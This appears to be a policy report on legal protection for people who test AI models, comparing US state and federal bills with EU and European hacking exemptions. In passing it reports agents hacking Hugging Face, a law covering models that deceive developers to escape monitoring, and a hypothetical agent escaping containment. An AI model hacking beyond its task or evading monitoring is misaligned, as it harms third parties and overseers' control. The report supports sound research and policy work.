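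These reasons are strongest when the model's answer could be used directly to cause harm, such as a working exploit, and when the company is removing safeguards. They are much weaker for a researcher who leaves the safeguards on and wants only to keep her account while she tests them. For a study of racial bias or bad medical advice, a registered plan and a way to appeal should be enough. Identity checks make sense for someone who tries to extract attack code, and institutional approval makes sense for the most dangerous tests.

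No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has rejected an applicant because of critical findings. Outsiders can't rule it out, because rejected applicants to Anthropic's research programme get no explanation. Without giving attackers useful information, both companies could publish how many people apply, how many they accept, how many of those accepted had a contact on the staff, and how often an appeal restores an account.

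## Would legislation protect researchers better than voluntary promises?

A well-drafted statute would protect researchers better than a promise, because it could bind developers, prosecutors and others who have promised nothing. But the existing laws that come closest to doing this don't clearly cover tests of how an AI model behaves. The new AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut give outside testers no protection, and the laws in Belgium and Portugal protect only the search for security vulnerabilities. The broadest wording is in a voluntary European code. Companies that sign it agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators, but they choose who the evaluators are.

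### What a statute can add, and what it risks

A single act of Congress could block a photographer's copyright claim, a cloud company's contract claim and a federal prosecution, none of which a developer's promise blocks. It could also protect people who test the models of companies that refuse to make such promises. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that several AI companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them. The paper doesn't name the companies, but more than two years later the bounty rules on Google's and xAI's own websites still contain no promise not to sue.

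A statute is also harder to withdraw than a voluntary promise, because repealing a federal law takes a vote of both houses of Congress. A developer can rewrite its bounty terms at any time, and the Justice Department can drop its charging policy on its own.

States can do less than Congress. California could void contract terms that forbid good-faith testing and amend its own computer crime law, but it could not stop a federal prosecutor from bringing charges or a developer from suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) or Section 1201.

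A legislature should not block every claim against researchers just because it can. If it barred the photographer's lawsuit, he would bear the loss from a test he had never agreed to. It can bar claims that depend on the developer's terms or permission without taking anything from outsiders. For other claims, a legal defence fund is fairer than immunity.

Statutes also fail in ways that company policies don't. If lawmakers protect only work on "vulnerabilities", a study of racial bias may go unprotected for decades. UK security researchers are still campaigning for a defence to be added to the Computer Misuse Act, which dates from 1990. OpenAI, by contrast, widened its safe harbor by updating a page on its website. Lawmakers may also require researchers to register or belong to an institution, which would exclude people like the artist Reid Southen.

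### What four state laws give outsiders

All four states regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. Their laws mention the public but give very little protection to people who test the models.

| Law | In effect from | What people outside the company get |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | January 2026 | A way to report incidents to the state and to contact the developer |
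| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2027 | The same, plus a published audit report each year, under a duty that starts in 2028 |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | October 2026, in stages | Notice to paying subscribers of limits that the company may impose |

The reporting channels in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) are of little use to a tester. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" require that someone has already suffered harm, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak before criminals do has no incident to report. The law also counts a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but not if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. State officials must review developers' reports, but they only "may" review reports from the public.

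The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges in the state from its duties when they do academic research on AI. This would matter if a college trained a very large model, but it isn't a safe harbor, because it doesn't stop a developer from suing a professor. The Act also leaves developers free to argue that someone else is responsible for a disaster. That could include a researcher who published a jailbreak, although the clause creates no new liability for her.

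The California, New York and Illinois acts each include a provision that they do not limit rights or remedies under existing law. A developer therefore keeps every contract and computer misuse claim it had before.

Illinois comes closest to requiring outside scrutiny. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Act as the first state law to mandate such audits. But the auditor's job is to check whether the company has complied with the Act, not to try to break the model, and the company may impose confidentiality rules. The audit requirement also doesn't protect researchers who test the model uninvited.

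The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires a company that sells AI subscriptions to tell customers in writing whether it may cut off their access and what limits it may impose in response to their conduct. A researcher who lives in Connecticut will at least know the risk before she pays. The company can still close her account, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule.

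The California, Illinois and Connecticut laws also protect employees who report dangers, and California's version would be a good model for protecting outside testers. It bars developers from enforcing contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway. Courts can award her legal fees and, when considering a temporary order, must weigh the chilling effect on her colleagues.

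A researcher can rarely prove why a company suspended her. Company promises don't solve this problem, but extending these rules to independent testers would. The law would also have to excuse the jailbreak itself, or the company could cite that as its legitimate reason for suspending her.

### Researchers who use models to test other systems

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten measures in seven states, including these four laws. Disclose.io, which publishes free safe harbor templates, focused mainly on people who use an AI model to look for security flaws in someone else's software with the owner's permission. None of the ten measures makes these researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbor.

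In its review, Disclose.io infers that the bills could still harm such research indirectly. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks would have one more reason to refuse a request that might come from a hacker, and little reason to check whether the user has permission. This is plausible, but the companies were already refusing such requests before the bills existed, so nobody can yet tell how much difference the laws make. The laws also concern disasters that kill or seriously injure dozens of people or cost over $1 billion, far beyond the scale of an authorised security test.

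Disclose.io's review recommends Connecticut's definition of "cyberattack" to other states because it covers only access that lacks or exceeds authorisation, so a test with the owner's permission is not an attack. The wording is good, but it has less effect than the review suggests. It applies only within the section on whistleblowers, where it helps to determine which dangers an employee may report. That section doesn't require developers to plan for cyberattacks, so the definition gives them no reason to treat authorised testers better.

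### Federal proposals

Klyman and colleagues asked Congress in June 2024 to include generative AI in the safe harbor of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which grew out of the Knight Institute's draft. They thought the bill's wording probably left out services such as OpenAI's API. They also drafted a clause to extend a Defense Department bug bounty from security holes to "unsafe model behaviors". The department's contracts would have to allow participation in the bounty where appropriate. A developer that makes no promises to the public might accept such a term to win a government contract, but the bounty would cover only models the department was building into its own work.

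In 2025, Stanford HAI called a safe harbor a top priority for policymakers, but in 2026 Congress focused more on who should pay when AI causes damage. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes the Senate subcommittee hearing that followed on 30 September. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, as the makers of other faulty products do. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for users as well as makers.

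The next day Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply the CFAA to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. MeriTalk mentions no exception for research.

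Without a safe harbor for researchers, the bill could make some tests legally riskier. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a harmless task in an isolated environment to find out whether it will break out. It does, and it damages another company's server. Under current law, she can argue that she never intended to access that server. Under the bill, a prosecutor could argue that she knowingly ran the agent and knew it might escape, because she was testing for that. Congress should protect researchers who took reasonable steps to contain the agent.

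Under the bill, a researcher's report that a company's agent can hack would give the company the knowledge that makes it liable. The company would then have a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to prefer that nobody had looked for it. A law that bases liability on what companies know should therefore also stop them from silencing people who report problems to them.

Other federal proposals also focus on developers. Senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that companies take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A House bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A House draft would make it easier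 for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026).

A duty to take reasonable steps could help testers indirectly, because a developer that banned researchers and ignored their reports would find it harder to show it had been careful. But none of these proposals is close to becoming law. The September hearing ended without agreement on next steps, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's position conflicted with that of the White House and much of his own party.

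### Hacking laws that excuse researchers

Belgium has one of the clearest statutory protections for security researchers. It first excused good-faith hacking in February 2023, and rewrote the rules in 2024 in the act that implements the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive. A researcher generally doesn't need the owner's permission. She commits none of the main hacking offences if she meets these conditions:

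- She has no intention to defraud or cause harm.
- She sends a brief notice to the system's owner and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of finding the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours.
- She does only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw and report it.
- She publishes nothing about the flaw without the Centre's consent.

The last condition is strict, but it lets a public body decide instead of the developer, so the developer can't keep a flaw secret by not replying.

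Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025, and it took effect in April 2026. The researcher must act only to find flaws she did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. She may not seek financial gain beyond her normal professional pay, which could be a problem for a freelancer who hopes for a bounty. She must report the flaws immediately to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre and, within ten days of the fix, delete any data she obtained. The law rules out certain methods, including phishing, stealing passwords, installing malware and overloading a service.

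Both countries wrote these exemptions for security holes. Some tests of model behaviour might still qualify in Belgium, because NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a "cyber threat" can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include actions that could harm a system's users or "other persons". A jailbreak that makes a chatbot write working ransomware arguably fits that definition, since a criminal could exploit it to harm others. A chatbot's tendency to give worse medical advice to one ethnic group does not fit well, because no attacker is involved.

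The exemptions matter most for tests that go beyond ordinary prompting. Suppose a researcher in Brussels finds a prompt that makes a chatbot return another customer's files. If she stops after confirming the leak and sends both reports on time, she has a good defence under Belgian criminal law. But she has no defence under the CFAA if the files were on a server in the United States. The exemption also doesn't waive the developer's terms or reopen her account.

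In January 2024 a German court fined a contractor €3,000 after he found that a password in a supplier's software opened a database containing the details of about 700,000 shoppers. That November the justice ministry published a draft law under which access would not be "unauthorised" if the person intended to find and report a security hole and needed the access to find it. The report could go to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity agency. The governing coalition collapsed that month, and the draft later lapsed. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty, but researchers can't rely on that promise in court.

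The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contained no defence for research or the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one for people who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. CyberUp, a campaign backed by security companies, wants courts to consider the balance of harm and benefit, whether the work was proportionate, and the person's intent and competence. The competence factor needs care, because a court could judge it by professional certificates, which many good testers of AI models don't have. Both the German draft and the British plan concern security vulnerabilities, so neither would clearly protect a study of bias or bad advice.

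### The right to data under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers data. It covers research on "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to public health, elections and fundamental rights. Studies of discrimination or self-harm advice therefore fit this law much better than they fit hacking laws.

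Researchers can get data by two routes. To get internal data, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can keep the data safe. The regulator in the country where the company is established decides whether to approve them. This route opened in October 2025. To get data that is already public on the service, they don't need a university post or a regulator's approval, but they must still meet the conditions on independence, funding and security.

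The European Commission has enforced the second route. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which was obstructing researchers. The Commission objected that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping. X has challenged the fine in court. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data.

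The European Commission found that X's ban on scraping breached the EU's Digital Services Act. The decision could also affect AI testing. ChatGPT must comply with the Act from January 2027, but OpenAI's consumer terms forbid automated extraction of output. By the Commission's reasoning, OpenAI may have to lift that ban for eligible researchers who collect public data from ChatGPT. US researchers have no comparable protection because Congress has not passed the Knight Institute's proposal.

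Under Article 40, a conversation a user has shared openly on the web probably counts as public, but ChatGPT's answer to a researcher's own prompt is as hard to classify as it is under the Knight Institute's bill. If the Commission decides that such answers count as public, researchers could automate large studies of ChatGPT despite its terms of service. Otherwise, Article 40 will mostly give them records of how other people use the product.

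### The EU code's promise not to retaliate

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside testing, and Meta refused to sign.

Companies that sign that chapter agree to give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" free access to their most capable models, including the models' written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They need not do so for a model that is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. The companies also agree that they "will not take any legal or technical retaliation against the independent external evaluators" over their tests or published findings. Technical retaliation includes closing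 an account, so this promise provides both a legal and a technical safe harbor.

In return, evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would materially increase the risk. This limit is much better for researchers than Anthropic's public disclosure policy, which sets no deadline for the company.

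The main weakness is that each company selects its evaluators, using criteria it publishes. A researcher who tests a model through an ordinary account can argue that she is also an independent external evaluator, but the clause reads more naturally as protecting the people the company has chosen. The Code also concentrates on the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation, so a study of racial bias might not qualify.

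The Code's legal force is indirect. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models for breaking the AI Act, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but a company that retaliated against an evaluator would find it harder to use the Code as proof of compliance. The evaluator has no clear right to enforce the promise.

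### Comparing the models

| Model | Scope | Who qualifies | Who decides | What it excuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Security holes, perhaps some jailbreaks | Anyone who meets the conditions | Courts; the national centre decides on publication | Hacking offences under Belgian law |
| Portugal | Security holes | Anyone who seeks no extra profit | Courts | Cybercrime offences under Portuguese law |
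| German draft of 2024 (lapsed) | Security holes | Anyone who intends to report | Courts | Unauthorised access under German law |
| Article 40, internal data | Systemic risks | Vetted members of research organisations | National regulators | Nothing; it gives a right to data |
| Article 40, public data | Systemic risks | Independent researchers, including those at nonprofits | The company first, then regulators | Breach of terms that block access |
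| EU Code of Practice | Severe risks from the most advanced models | Evaluators whom the company selects | The company, under EU supervision | Anything the company could punish, if the evaluator meets the conditions |
| Senate platform bill (not passed) | Social media research | Anyone with a qualifying project | Courts, under federal rules | Data collection, against platforms' lawsuits |

Belgium has the best rule on who qualifies, because it depends on what people do instead of where they work. The Belgian law is too narrow in scope for AI, but Article 40 shows that lawmakers can define harm to include more than security holes. Only the Code deals with account closures, the penalty AI testers have actually suffered.

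A good statute would protect anyone who follows published rules of conduct, cover tests for any harmful model behaviour, and forbid both lawsuits and account suspensions in response to good-faith tests. It would also let a public body decide how long dangerous details should stay secret. Researchers would need advance approval only for tests on models with their safeguards removed, or for tests whose outputs are dangerous in themselves.

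Such a law would be harder to pass than a hacking defence, because it would restrict which customers companies could drop. Lawmakers could start by barring claims for breach of terms and unauthorised access over good-faith tests. Developers would lose little if, as seems to be the case, none has ever brought such a claim against an independent tester. Lawmakers could add rules on accounts once regulators had some experience of judging disputes. In the meantime, a developer could extend the Code's promise to everyone who follows its disclosure rules.
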